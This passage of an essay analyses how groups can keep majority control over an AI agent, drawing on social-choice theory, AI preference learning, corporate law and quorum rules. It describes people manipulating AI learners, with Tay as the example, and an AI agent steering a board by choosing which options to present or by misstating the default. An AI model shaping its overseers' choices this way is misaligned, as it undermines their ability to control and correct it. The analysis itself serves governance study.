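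In practice, reward models also have to judge responses that nobody has rated, so they score features that many responses share instead of giving each response its own score. The survey describes a proof that such a model can rank response A above response B even when every rater prefers B, because getting that pair wrong improves the overall fit. Even a unanimous board therefore can't be certain that training will follow its preference on a particular point.

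Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged how helpful a response was and others how harmless, but the data did not indicate which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one 25 percent of the time. A model that judged each response by the bottom of its range did so 13 percent of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers.

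For a board, this would work rather like a veto. An option that a few members strongly reject would score badly even if the rest liked it. That may suit an agent that can lose a lot of money, but it gives a majority less control. The developers also decide how far down the range of scores to look.

### Learning from what people do

An AI could also learn what people want by watching them act. In the simplest version, called an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person whose preferences it doesn't know, using the person's actions as evidence. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people. Each person has private preferences and demonstrates some behavior. The robot infers from the demonstrations what everyone wants, then acts to maximize the group's total satisfaction.

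A person teaching a robot alone shares its goal and so has every reason to teach it well, but when several people teach the same robot, each would like it to favor them. Gibbard's theorem applies to demonstrations as well as votes, so people will sometimes do better by demonstrating behavior they don't want.

Fickinger and colleagues showed that the best lie is easy to calculate for a common type of learning method that makes the robot's behavior match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose each board member trades by hand for a while and the agent copies the average daily amount. The member who prefers 10 million dollars would trade 59 million, the same figure he or she would write down if the board averaged its members' limits. An earlier paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), tested such lies in a small simulation with two people. The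 second person did best by behaving honestly when their preferences were similar, but by misleading the robot when their preferences were far apart.

The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. In less than a day, a group of pranksters got it to mix racist remarks into its conversation, partly by sending it extreme messages. This is the same kind of exaggeration as the member's 59 million.

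The proposed remedy depends on demonstrations having consequences of their own. If the member has to trade 59 million dollars of their own division's money, lying becomes expensive. Fickinger and colleagues call a situation "collegial" when people's own actions, rather than the robot's, get them enough of what they want to make honesty worthwhile. They write β for how much a person cares about the results of the demonstration relative to those of the robot's later behavior. If satisfaction with any action is a whole number from 0 to M, everyone does best to be honest whenever β is greater than M.

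When there is only one action to choose, a person who demonstrates something other than a favorite action loses at least one point, and that loss counts β times. The robot's later action can bring the person at most M points, so lying can't leave them better off if β is at least M.

If satisfaction is scored from 0 to 10, this condition requires members to care more than ten times as much about their own demonstrations as about everything the agent does afterwards. By comparison, if an agent watches for one month and then trades for ten years, and all months matter equally, β is only 1/120. The condition is even stricter if satisfaction need not be a whole number, because a person may have a second choice almost as good as the first and lose almost nothing by demonstrating it instead. Smaller values of β still reduce the opportunities for manipulation. In a plurality vote with three voters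 and three options, the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when it is 1.

The approach therefore seems best suited to an AI that works alongside people who still do much of the work themselves, and least useful for an AI that takes over the work. Even where it makes people honest, it doesn't put the majority in control, because the robot aims for the highest total satisfaction. One member who would gain six points outweighs five who would lose one point each. To make such sums possible, the earlier paper assumes that each person's satisfaction adds up to the same total across all the options.

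### Members who disagree about the facts

Members can also disagree about what will happen. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if they share the same beliefs, any efficient policy for their agent maximizes a weighted sum of their satisfaction, with fixed weights. A policy is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for another. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, proved that when members' beliefs differ, the weights of an efficient policy must shift over time towards whoever predicted the agent's observations better.

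*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with fixed weights using a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and none of it at 0, whatever its color. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this arrangement. But a robot that gives their preferences equal, fixed weights would always halve the cake, because halving it yields a total of 40 and giving it all to one person yields only 30.

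In general, each member's weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the agent has since observed. Suppose two members of the trading board start with equal weights, and the first gives a probability of 0.8 to a sharp fall in the market this year, while the second gives it 0.4. If the market falls, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, so the agent gives the first member's wishes twice as much weight as the second's. If it doesn't fall, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.6, or 1 to 3.

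Both members have reason to accept this at the start, because each expects to average 58 percent of the weight and the other member 42 percent. The first member expects to end up with two-thirds of the weight with probability 0.8 and a quarter of it with probability 0.2. The second expects one-third with probability 0.4 and three-quarters with probability 0.6.

The rule favors the better forecaster's goals as well as their predictions. Trusting the predictions seems fair, but the member who foresaw the fall may want larger bonuses for executives, and the agent will now care more about that. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) acknowledges that this is counterintuitive but points out that it follows from efficiency alone. If members reject the rule, they pass up a deal that all of them would prefer at the time of the agreement.

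After the market has fallen, the members might not both still accept the deal. The second member is down to a third of the weight. By that member's own estimate, another bet of the same kind would bring this up to 44 percent on average, but going back to equal weights and then betting would bring it to 58 percent, so the member wants to start again. Efficiency, as Desai and colleagues define it, is judged before the agent has done anything, so it gives the loser no reason to keep to the bargain. Critch and Russell say that such a contract helps only if the principals remain willing to uphold it once its bets are settled, and they leave the case of principals who keep some control over the agent for future work.

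What happens next depends on the rules for changing the agent's instructions. If both members must agree to any change, the winner refuses and the new weights stand. On the full board, a majority can change them. Suppose four members gave the fall a probability of 0.8, the other five gave it 0.4, and all nine started with equal weights. After the fall, the four hold about 62 percent of the weight, but the other five are still a majority and could vote to make the weights equal again. If the members expect this, the bet is worth much less to the four, and the gain that justified the arrangement shrinks or disappears. If the board makes the weights permanent, it keeps the gain but fails the test for control, because five of nine members can no longer change what the AI does.

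The bet also depends on members being honest. Critch notes that they may have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, and that his theorem doesn't prevent this. An efficient deal can still be unfair, since an agent that serves only one member is efficient.

### Asking the public

A company that trains a model for millions of people can't ask all of them to rate its answers, but it can ask a sample of them what rules the model should follow. LaCroix argues that alignment needs both better training and institutions through which the people affected by an AI can contest its objectives. Two developers have tried something like this.

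In 2023, the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, or list of principles, for a language model. In constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of responses according to such a list, and its choices replace many of the judgments by human raters in preference training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The organizers recruited a sample that resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

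Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organizers favored statements that both groups supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 85 percent of each group accepts scores about 0.72, while one accepted by everybody in the first group and half of the second scores 0.5. That statement would rank lower even if the first group made up four-fifths of the participants, so that 90 percent of all participants supported it. The organizers chose this rule, which protects the smaller group but gives the majority less influence than a simple count of supporters would.

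About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's list emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

Participants had no control over several important steps. The organizers wrote the statements that people saw first, removed some submissions, combined similar ones and reworded the rest for training. They also decided what to do with the model, which was a research experiment. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its products.

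OpenAI has used public preferences to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible responses to prompts on sensitive subjects, then compared their rankings with what the Model Spec appeared to recommend. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes to the document, and its staff accepted some and rejected others. They rejected one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular groups because OpenAI was worried about persuasion on a large scale.

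Rejecting that change may well have been right, and a sample of 1,000 people has no obvious authority over everyone else who uses the product. But in both projects the company chose the questions, and a majority of participants could not have made it train a model differently or release one. OpenAI's participants also had less direct influence on the model's behavior, since an amended document has no effect until the company trains a model to follow it.

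## Who decides what is voted on

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions they put to the public. On most boards the chair chooses what the members vote on, and can change the outcome this way without casting an extra vote. If the members' preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can often pick the winner. Even without a cycle, someone with the sole right to make proposals can use the members' dislike of the default to pass a proposal that goes further than a majority wants.

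### The order of the votes

In the trading board's cycle over falling markets, stopping (A) beats carrying on (B), B beats selling everything (C), and C beats A. The chair can therefore get any of the three options by holding the first vote between the other two. If the chair wants A, for example, the first vote is between B and C, and B wins but then loses to A.

Members can defend themselves by looking ahead. If they know that the winner of B against C will face A, the three who rank B first can see that B would lose to A. A is their last choice, so they should vote for C, which will then beat A. But a chair who expects this can announce a different order, with A against C first and the winner against B. In the second vote, A would beat B but C would lose to B, so the first vote is in effect a choice between A and B, and A wins.

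Members who don't look ahead can end up with an option they all like less than the one they started with. Suppose A is in force and the board lets the operations manager draw up the agenda. The manager adds option D, which is to stop trading and pay a friend's consulting firm a million dollars to watch the market. All nine members think D is slightly worse than A but better than anything they rank below A. The manager arranges three votes, in which C replaces A, B replaces C and D replaces B, each time by six to three. D is now in force, although all nine members prefer A.

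The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how general this is when options vary along two or more dimensions, such as how much the agent may trade and how much of that may be in foreign shares. Unless some option can survive every challenge, which is very unlikely, a chain of majority votes leads from almost any option to almost any other, and it may end at an option that every member considers worse than the first. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) showed this for members who prefer whatever lies closest to their favorite point, and *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to almost any smoothly varying preferences.

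The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because it depends on several conditions. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what an agenda-setter would need to be all-powerful. The agenda-setter would have to know every member's preferences and be free to choose the order of the votes and the number of options. The members would have to act on tiny differences between options and vote sincerely, either because they hear of each proposal only when it comes up or because they don't look ahead.

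Feld and his co-authors also show why it is hard to lead a group far from its center. Each member's favorite combination of settings can be drawn as a point on a map. A median line is one with no more than half of the points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one spot, that spot beats every other option. Usually they don't, and the smallest circle that touches all of them, called the yolk, measures how far the board is from having a stable middle. In any given direction, an option loses only to options between itself and its mirror image across a median line. Since every median line passes through the yolk, one vote can move the outcome further from the center by at most the yolk's diameter. If the diameter is $500,000, moving the outcome from the center to a point $6 million away takes at least 12 votes. It would probably take many more, with proposals swinging widely from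 side to side, and the members would presumably notice.

Parliaments in the British and American tradition usually put the status quo to a vote last. If A is the status quo, the final vote must be between A and one other option, and only C can beat A, so a chair who wants B can't get it by any ordering. The best the chair can do is offer only the option they like most among those that beat the status quo.

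This protection weakens if the chair can come back with another proposal. Suppose C is in force and the chair ranks A first, B second and C last. A would lose to C, so with only one vote the chair should propose B. With two votes, the chair can propose A first. If the members reject it, the chair will propose B, which will beat C. Members who look ahead are therefore choosing between A now and B later, and six of them prefer A, so A passes. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, proved more generally that, given enough rounds, an agenda-setter who can tailor each proposal to the result of the last vote gets their favorite outcome, whatever the default. This holds if, for every option other than the favorite, there is another that both the agenda-setter and a majority like better.

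The trading limit doesn't meet that condition. Once the limit is 4, no majority prefers any other figure, so the chair can't get it changed. Until then, a chair with the sole right to make proposals has considerable power.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) pointed out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* that in many decisions one group writes the proposal, and the voters can only accept it or fall back on the default. Economists used to assume instead that two candidates competing for office would both offer what the median voter wants, so public spending would end up near that.

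Suppose the default is a limit of 0, so the agent can't trade without approval. The chair wants a limit of 10, only the chair can make a proposal, and the board will vote once. Members accept a proposal if it is closer than 0 to the limit they prefer. The member who prefers 4 will accept anything under 8, because a limit of 7.9 is 3.9 away and a limit of 0 is 4 away. The members who prefer 6, 7, 8 and 10 will accept 7.9 too, so the chair proposes it and wins by five to four.

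If the default *d* is below 4, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 8 − *d*, so the chair can get more when the default is worse for the median member.

| Default limit | Chair's best move | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Propose just under 8 | Just under 8 |
| 2 | Propose just under 6 | Just under 6 |
| 4 | None | 4 |
| 6 | Keep the question off the agenda | 6 |
| 10 | Keep the question off the agenda | 10 |

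In the last two rows the chair benefits when no one makes a proposal, since a majority would vote for a lower limit if anyone proposed one. A cautious chair could exploit the same default to lower the limit. If the limit is 10 and a chair who wants 0 makes the only proposal, 0 passes by five to four, because the five members who prefer 4 or less are closer to 0 than to 10.

With a default of 0, the board has voted properly for a limit of 7.9, and the minutes will show a majority in favor. But five members would prefer a limit of 4 and can't get it if the chair objects, so the board fails the test for control.

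The chair's offer works only if the members believe it is final. If the median member expects the chair to return next week with 5, refusing 7.9 is sensible. An approaching deadline, or a rule against raising the same question twice in a year, makes it more believable that the offer is final.

What members believe about the default also matters. If they know that the old limit of 3 stays in force after a failed vote, the chair can get just under 5. If they wrongly think that the agent must stop trading altogether, the chair can get just under 8. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) studies the case in which only the agenda-setter knows what will happen if a proposal fails. Careful voters then treat the proposal as a clue to that outcome, and the agenda-setter has to allow for this when writing it. A board does something similar when it asks why the chair wants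 a vote at all.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts were a natural place to look for this kind of power. School officials proposed a budget, and voters accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the district could spend only an amount fixed under the state constitution, which in many districts was too little to keep the schools open. Officials could try again a limited number of times in the same year. Some districts did close their schools for several months.

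Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Voters passed the first proposal in 69 of them, the second in 25, the third in 13 and the fourth in four. The economists used a typical household's income, share of the tax bill and number of schoolchildren to estimate how much it would want to spend, and found that the default made a further difference to what officials proposed. Officials proposed 14.3 percent more where the default was just too low to run the schools, a threshold estimated at about $211 per student, than where it was just high enough. The 14.3 percent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error consistent with anything from about 4 to 25 percent.

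Voters also behaved as though state grants to their district didn't exist, so the default looked worse to them than it was. The grants added about 30 percent to proposed spending and did not reduce local taxes.

Some findings fit the theory less well. An official who doesn't know how many supporters will turn out should start high and make a lower offer after each defeat. But of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 put the same budget to voters again, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. Officials may have expected more parents to vote once closure looked likely, which would have let them pass a budget without cutting it.

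A change in the law provides better evidence than a comparison between districts, because districts with very low defaults might differ from the others in ways the data didn't capture. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon let districts that lost a vote spend at least as much as they had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat. In the trading example, the change is like moving the default from 0 to near the current limit.

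The size of the group may matter as well. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 school districts in New York State for the 1975–76 school year. Proposals in large districts looked more like the work of officials seeking the biggest possible budget, while those in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps officials in a small district know their voters better, or fear them more. A procedure that works for a board of nine may therefore not work for a million shareholders.

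### What shareholders can put to a vote

Shareholders vote on far fewer matters than a board does. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the directors manage the company and the shareholders elect the directors. Shareholders also vote on mergers and charter changes, but normally only after the board has proposed them. They can change the bylaws on their own. In 2008, however, Delaware's Supreme Court held in *CA v. AFSCME* that a bylaw may regulate how directors reach decisions but may not force them to act against their duties to the company.

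If a majority of shareholders wants the trading agent's limit to be 4, they could pass a resolution asking for it, but the directors would be free to ignore it. They might be able to adopt a bylaw requiring the board to review the limit every year, but a bylaw that set the limit itself would probably face a court challenge. Their surest method is to replace the directors, which may take until the next annual meeting, or longer if only some seats are up for election each year.

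Shareholders' power to elect directors depends on who nominates the candidates. In most elections the board nominates one candidate for each seat. At a company that elects directors by plurality, an unopposed nominee wins with a single vote. Many large companies now ask directors who fail to win a majority to resign, but the board usually decides whether to accept the resignation. A shareholder who wants a real contest has to find candidates and pay for a campaign. American rules made this somewhat easier in 2022 by requiring both sides to list all the candidates on their ballot cards, so shareholders can pick some from each side.

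Shareholders get resolutions onto the ballot mainly through Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It requires a listed company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal, of up to 500 words, in the voting materials it sends to all shareholders. Under thresholds adopted in 2020, the shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The company may leave out proposals that would be improper under state law or that concern its "ordinary business". Most proposals are therefore worded as requests.

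Apple tried to keep a shareholder proposal about AI off the ballot at its 2024 annual meeting. The proposal came from the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, and asked for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The SEC's staff refused to let Apple omit it, and more than a third of the votes cast were in favor. Even if a majority had voted for it, the board could have declined to write the report, because the resolution was only a request.

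It has since become harder for shareholders to put proposals on the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that, for the season ending in September 2026, it would stop giving its view on most disputes over whether a company may exclude a proposal, which left companies to rely largely on their own judgment. A 2025 Texas law lets certain listed companies require proposers to hold $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the voting stock. Companies argue that small holders waste everyone's time with proposals that rarely pass. That is sometimes true, but a high threshold also blocks proposals that large holders would support but would never have made themselves.

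Managers have an advantage even after a question reaches the ballot. The legal scholar Yair Listokin, in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (2008), examined resolutions that managers had put to shareholders. If managers could neither foresee nor affect the results, about as many resolutions should narrowly fail as narrowly pass. Listokin found that managers were overwhelmingly more likely to win narrowly than to lose narrowly. He concluded that they learn how the count is going and act on it. Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger, in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019), found a similar imbalance around 50 percent in votes on shareholders' own proposals, which managers usually oppose.

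These results don't require fraud. Most shareholders vote before the meeting, and managers who see that they are slightly behind can telephone a few large funds or postpone the meeting. They can also withdraw a motion they expect to lose, and defeats missing for that reason reflect the managers' choice of motions rather than their influence over voters. Withdrawal would only make narrow defeats rarer, while successful lobbying would also add narrow victories. Persuading a fund to change its vote is legitimate, but the managers' opponents generally don't see the running count and can't spend the company's money.

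Investors may have more influence in private meetings than through resolutions. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the premise that people working on AI governance have paid little attention to investors. It draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. Most attendees work in stewardship, the part of an investment firm that votes its shares and talks to companies. A fund manager who can get a meeting with the chief executive can raise any subject, but the people whose savings the fund invests have no such access.

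### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with shares open to people, funds and governments all over the world. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He thinks the present arrangement already resembles this in some ways. His main argument is that property rights and company law already exist and have survived many tests, whereas a new international body might take years to set up and might never get the support of the companies and governments involved.

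He also argues that the model would spread the benefits more evenly than nationalization. He puts the Gini index of world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. The comparison is reasonable for money, but he extends it to influence, which depends on more than how many shares people own.

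Bostrom's example has three classes of shares with equal rights to profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The founders and other key parties might hold the third class. If a company issued 1 billion shares of the first class, 100 million of the second and 3 million of the third, the third class would have 60 percent of the votes and less than 0.3 percent of the shares. Its holders could elect every director and reject any resolution. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely held too. But he also says that AI companies avoid stock markets partly because founders could lose control and activist investors could cause trouble, and he suggests special share classes as one way to reassure them. Share classes that persuade founders to sell shares to the public could therefore also prevent public shareholders from deciding any vote.

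Without special shares, most people would still vote through intermediaries. According to Bostrom, three large asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about 25 percent of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares this to electing representatives, but savers don't elect an index fund's managers. They can move their money, but a saver who leaves because of how a fund votes on AI also gives up its fee rate and investment strategy.

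The test for control also includes how quickly a majority could act. Bostrom expects events to move so fast at times that regulators can't keep up, and he compares the people running an AGI company to field commanders who must use their own judgment. He writes that the faster things move, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. Shareholders who can replace the directors once a year would have almost no say at such a moment. He suggests closer ties with government, including officials stationed inside the company, and a board that meets more often than usual. Those measures could restrain the executives, but they would serve the government or the directors rather than the shareholders.

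One objection to the model is that it could make founders and early investors immensely rich for doing something dangerous. Bostrom answers that society shouldn't retroactively punish people who invested under the existing rules, although governments could add higher tax brackets for enormous gains. Others doubt that foreign investors could trust American promises. He replies that foreigners still buy American assets, which suggests they trust American property law more than the country's other commitments. Critics have also asked what would stop a company from using AGI to seize power. He replies that the company can refuse to build a system it considers too risky and the host government can forbid it, whereas a government project would have only one possible veto.

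The two vetoes are an advantage if the danger is that somebody will do something reckless. They give shareholders less power than it might seem, because a veto can keep the default in place but can't choose what replaces it, and the company's veto belongs in practice to its executives and directors. If both they and the government want to proceed, widely held shares don't provide a third veto.

Forethought draws the opposite conclusion from similar worries. It argues that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power, and that a coalition of democratic governments should lead the project. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, weighted partly by size, so that none could gain votes by using AGI to increase its population rapidly. The weights could eventually become very unfair, however. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding commitment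 to renegotiate after some years. This commitment helps against an agenda-setter because the question returns on a set date even if nobody in charge wants to discuss it.

### When an AI writes the options

Boards rarely write their own briefing papers, and an AI agent could easily take over the job. Suppose the trading board asks its agent for three sensible limits, and it offers 6, 8 and 10, with accurate figures on the costs of each. A majority prefers 6 to either of the others, so the agent's limit becomes 6. The board voted freely and nobody lied to it, but a majority would have preferred 4, which wasn't on the list.

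The agent may not be trying to steer the board. It could have left out low limits because its training examples came from firms that trade more, or because the operations manager asked it for "ambitious but realistic" options. The second case is more troubling because the manager would have set the agenda with a single sentence that the members never see.

An AI would also handle several of the difficulties of agenda control better than a human chair. Feld and his co-authors listed the need to know everyone's preferences among the main obstacles. An agent that reads the members' messages and remembers how they voted can estimate their preferences and test thousands of agendas against those estimates before suggesting one. It can also explain the same proposal differently to each member.

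Researchers have built a benign system with some of these abilities. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that reads a small group's opinions on a political question and drafts statements that all the members might accept. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election before showing people the leading drafts. The members then criticize the winning statement and the model revises it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, which is a good sign for its use in finding agreement. But the simulated election eliminates most of the drafts without any person voting, so a bias in the predictions could remove a statement that the group would have chosen.

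A summary that describes the default badly could lead a board to make a mistake like that of Oregon's voters, who overlooked a grant that was on the public record. If the agent writes that trading authority "will lapse" without a new vote when the old limit would remain, members may accept a much higher limit. Nine members who rely on the same summary will probably all miss the mistake.

A board can reduce the danger by having the agent state the default first, in words the company's lawyer has checked, and by keeping the prompt that produced the options with the minutes. It could also get a second list of options from another developer's model. Both lists may still leave out the same options if the models learned from similar material, so members need a way to add their own.

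### Opening the agenda

The most direct remedy is to let any member propose or amend. Suppose the default is 0, the chair proposes 7.9, and a member moves to change it to 4. The amendment passes by five to four. The board then prefers 4 to 0 by six to two, with the member who favors 2 indifferent. The chair gains nothing from proposing first, and the board passes the test for control as long as the chair can neither refuse the amendment nor withdraw the motion.

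Free amendment works less well when preferences form a cycle, because whoever ends the discussion picks the winner. The board could set a closing time in advance and then vote on all the options at once, using a rule that doesn't depend on their order, such as the median grade. Members might still rush in proposals at the last minute, but no single person would control the order.

It is impractical to let everyone in a large group speak. Switzerland lets citizens force a vote by collecting signatures, and lets parliament put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Voters can accept both and say in a separate question which should prevail if both pass. This can prevent a proposal from winning because its opponents split their votes. Suppose the board could choose between the default of 0, the chair's 7.9 and a rival proposal of 4, with each member voting for only one. The four members who prefer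 6, 7, 8 and 10 would choose 7.9. The other five would split between 0 and 4, and the chair's proposal would win. If members instead vote on each proposal against the default and then on which proposal they prefer, 4 wins.

Setting the number of signatures required is difficult because a high threshold gives control of the agenda back to those who can pay for a campaign, while a low one may overwhelm voters with proposals, since AI makes them very easy to write. It seems better to count supporters than the dollars they hold, because the aim is to find out whether a question interests the members in general, not just a rich one. This would be a large change for shareholders, since most of their rights depend on the value of their shares.

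A group could also choose some members at random to set the agenda. If three of the nine board members are drawn by lot and propose the middle of their three figures, they have a 55 percent chance of proposing 3, 4 or 6, and they can never propose 0 or 10. A single member drawn by lot would propose 0 or 10 two times in nine. The panel is harder to capture than a permanent chair because nobody knows in advance whom to lobby. It can still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the other members need the right to amend its proposal.

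Public bodies have given randomly selected citizens a role in public votes without letting them decide what is voted on. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a randomly selected panel of voters hears from both sides of a ballot measure and writes a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet. The panel can correct a misleading campaign, but it doesn't choose the question. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 randomly selected members and a chair, recommended changes to the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban in 2018. The assembly had real influence over the choice voters faced, but the Irish parliament set its topics and decided what to do with its recommendations.

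## Quorum rules and low turnout

Letting every member propose and amend is of little use if most of them don't turn up, because the few who do can still change the agent's instructions. Quorum rules guard against this, but they differ in what they count. Many countries require a minimum turnout for referendums, which gives the side that expects to lose a reason to stay at home.

### What a quorum counts

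An attendance quorum counts the people at a meeting, however they vote. According to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 216*, a page in an online casebook on company law, the quorum exists to make those who meet representative enough that their votes reflect the will of all the stockholders. It protects absent members from decisions made by a few people who meet when most others are away.

A participation quorum is the minimum number of ballots needed to make a vote valid when no meeting is required, as in a referendum. It prevents a small, enthusiastic group from deciding for a large electorate when others are too busy to vote. The usual threshold is half of the electorate.

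Under an approval quorum, a measure passes only if it gets more votes for than against and the votes for it reach a set share of the electorate, commonly between 25 and 40 percent. This protects the existing rule from a change that few people want, even if hardly anyone votes against it.

### Three members who bind nine

Suppose the trading board has an attendance quorum of five and decides by a majority of those present. Three members can then bind all nine. If the daily limit is 4 million dollars and the members who prefer 0, 1, 7, 8 and 10 million attend, a motion to raise it to 8 million passes three to two. With everyone present, it would have lost five to three, with the member who prefers 6 million indifferent. The absent members can reverse the vote at the next meeting, but until then the agent may trade up to 8 million dollars a day. A chair who knows when the others are traveling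 can also pick a meeting date that favors one side.

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a majority of all the seats is a quorum unless the company's own rules require more or its bylaws allow fewer, down to a third of the seats. With the lowest quorum, three directors could hold a valid meeting of a nine-seat board, and two of them could decide. A motion needs votes from a majority of the directors present, not just of those voting, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If five directors attend and two vote yes, one votes no and two abstain, the motion fails.

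Similar rules apply to shareholders under *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* of the Delaware Code and the sections that follow it. The Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2026) confirms that the default quorum is still a majority of the voting power and that no company may set it below a third.

| Body | Quorum | Enough votes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-seat board, default | 5 directors | 3 directors |
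| Nine-seat board, legal minimum | 3 directors | 2 directors |
| Shareholders, default | Just over 50% of shares | Just over 25% of shares |
| Shareholders, legal minimum | 33.3% of shares | Just over 16.7% of shares |

Low quorums also change the balance between large and small shareholders. In the earlier example, a founder with 48 percent of the shares had no more voting power than either of two funds with 26 percent each, but that assumed everyone voted. With a quorum of one-third, the founder could hold a valid meeting alone and decide everything, while neither fund could meet the quorum by itself.

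A company can adjourn a meeting that lacks a quorum and continue it later. It can also adjourn to collect more proxies, which are authorizations to vote for absent shareholders. This adds to the advantage managers already have in close votes.

### Winning by staying at home

Of 100 voters, 45 favor a measure, 15 oppose it and 40 won't vote. The participation quorum is 50. If the opponents vote, turnout is 60 and the measure passes by 45 to 15. If they stay home, turnout is 45 and the measure fails.

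The boycott has to be nearly complete, since five opponents voting out of habit would bring turnout to the quorum of 50, and the measure would pass by 45 to 5. It also can't work if 50 supporters all vote. But supporters seldom all vote, and people who are ill, indifferent or on holiday also lower turnout. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, gives a more extreme example in its guidance on referendums, with 48 percent of the electorate in favor and 5 percent against. If the 5 percent don't vote, the measure fails for lack of a quorum. Opponents may also choose not to campaign, which makes other people less likely to vote.

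The same trick works on a board with an attendance quorum. Suppose a board of nine has a quorum of five, the limit is 9, and six members support a proposal to change it to 4. Two of the six are away. If the three opponents attend, the motion passes by four to three. If they stay away, only four members are present, too few for a quorum, and the limit remains 9. If all six supporters had attended, they would have had a quorum without the opponents. A majority on a small board can therefore protect itself by turning up, which is hardly ever possible for a million shareholders.

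*Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) analyzes mathematically how opponents of a measure choose whether to vote. An opponent's vote can matter in two ways: it can defeat a measure that was ahead by one vote, or it can bring turnout up to the quorum and so help the measure pass. If all the other opponents stay at home, one opponent's vote can't defeat the measure but could still help it pass, so staying at home is always a stable strategy for opponents as a group.

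Staying home can also hurt the opponents. Suppose the quorum is 40, 42 voters favor the measure and 48 oppose it. The opponents stay home because they expect the supporters to fall slightly short of the quorum. All 42 supporters vote, and the measure passes although more people oppose it. In the model, this mistake is possible only if the quorum is below half of the electorate, since otherwise supporters who reach it alone are a majority.

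An experiment with groups the size of the trading board found both mistakes. In *What are the best quorum rules?*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019) had 216 students in Heidelberg vote in groups of nine. In each round, a computer randomly gave each student a cost of voting and assigned them to support either the status quo or change. Members of the winning side received 425 points, and everyone who voted received 25 points to represent a sense of civic duty. The study compared voting without a quorum, a participation quorum of four, an approval quorum of three, and a rejection quorum, under which four votes against a change defeat it even if five people vote for it.

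When change was slightly more popular than the status quo, the average chance that a status quo supporter would vote fell from 46 percent without a quorum to 25 percent with a participation quorum. The researchers used voting rates like these to calculate how often the status quo would win.

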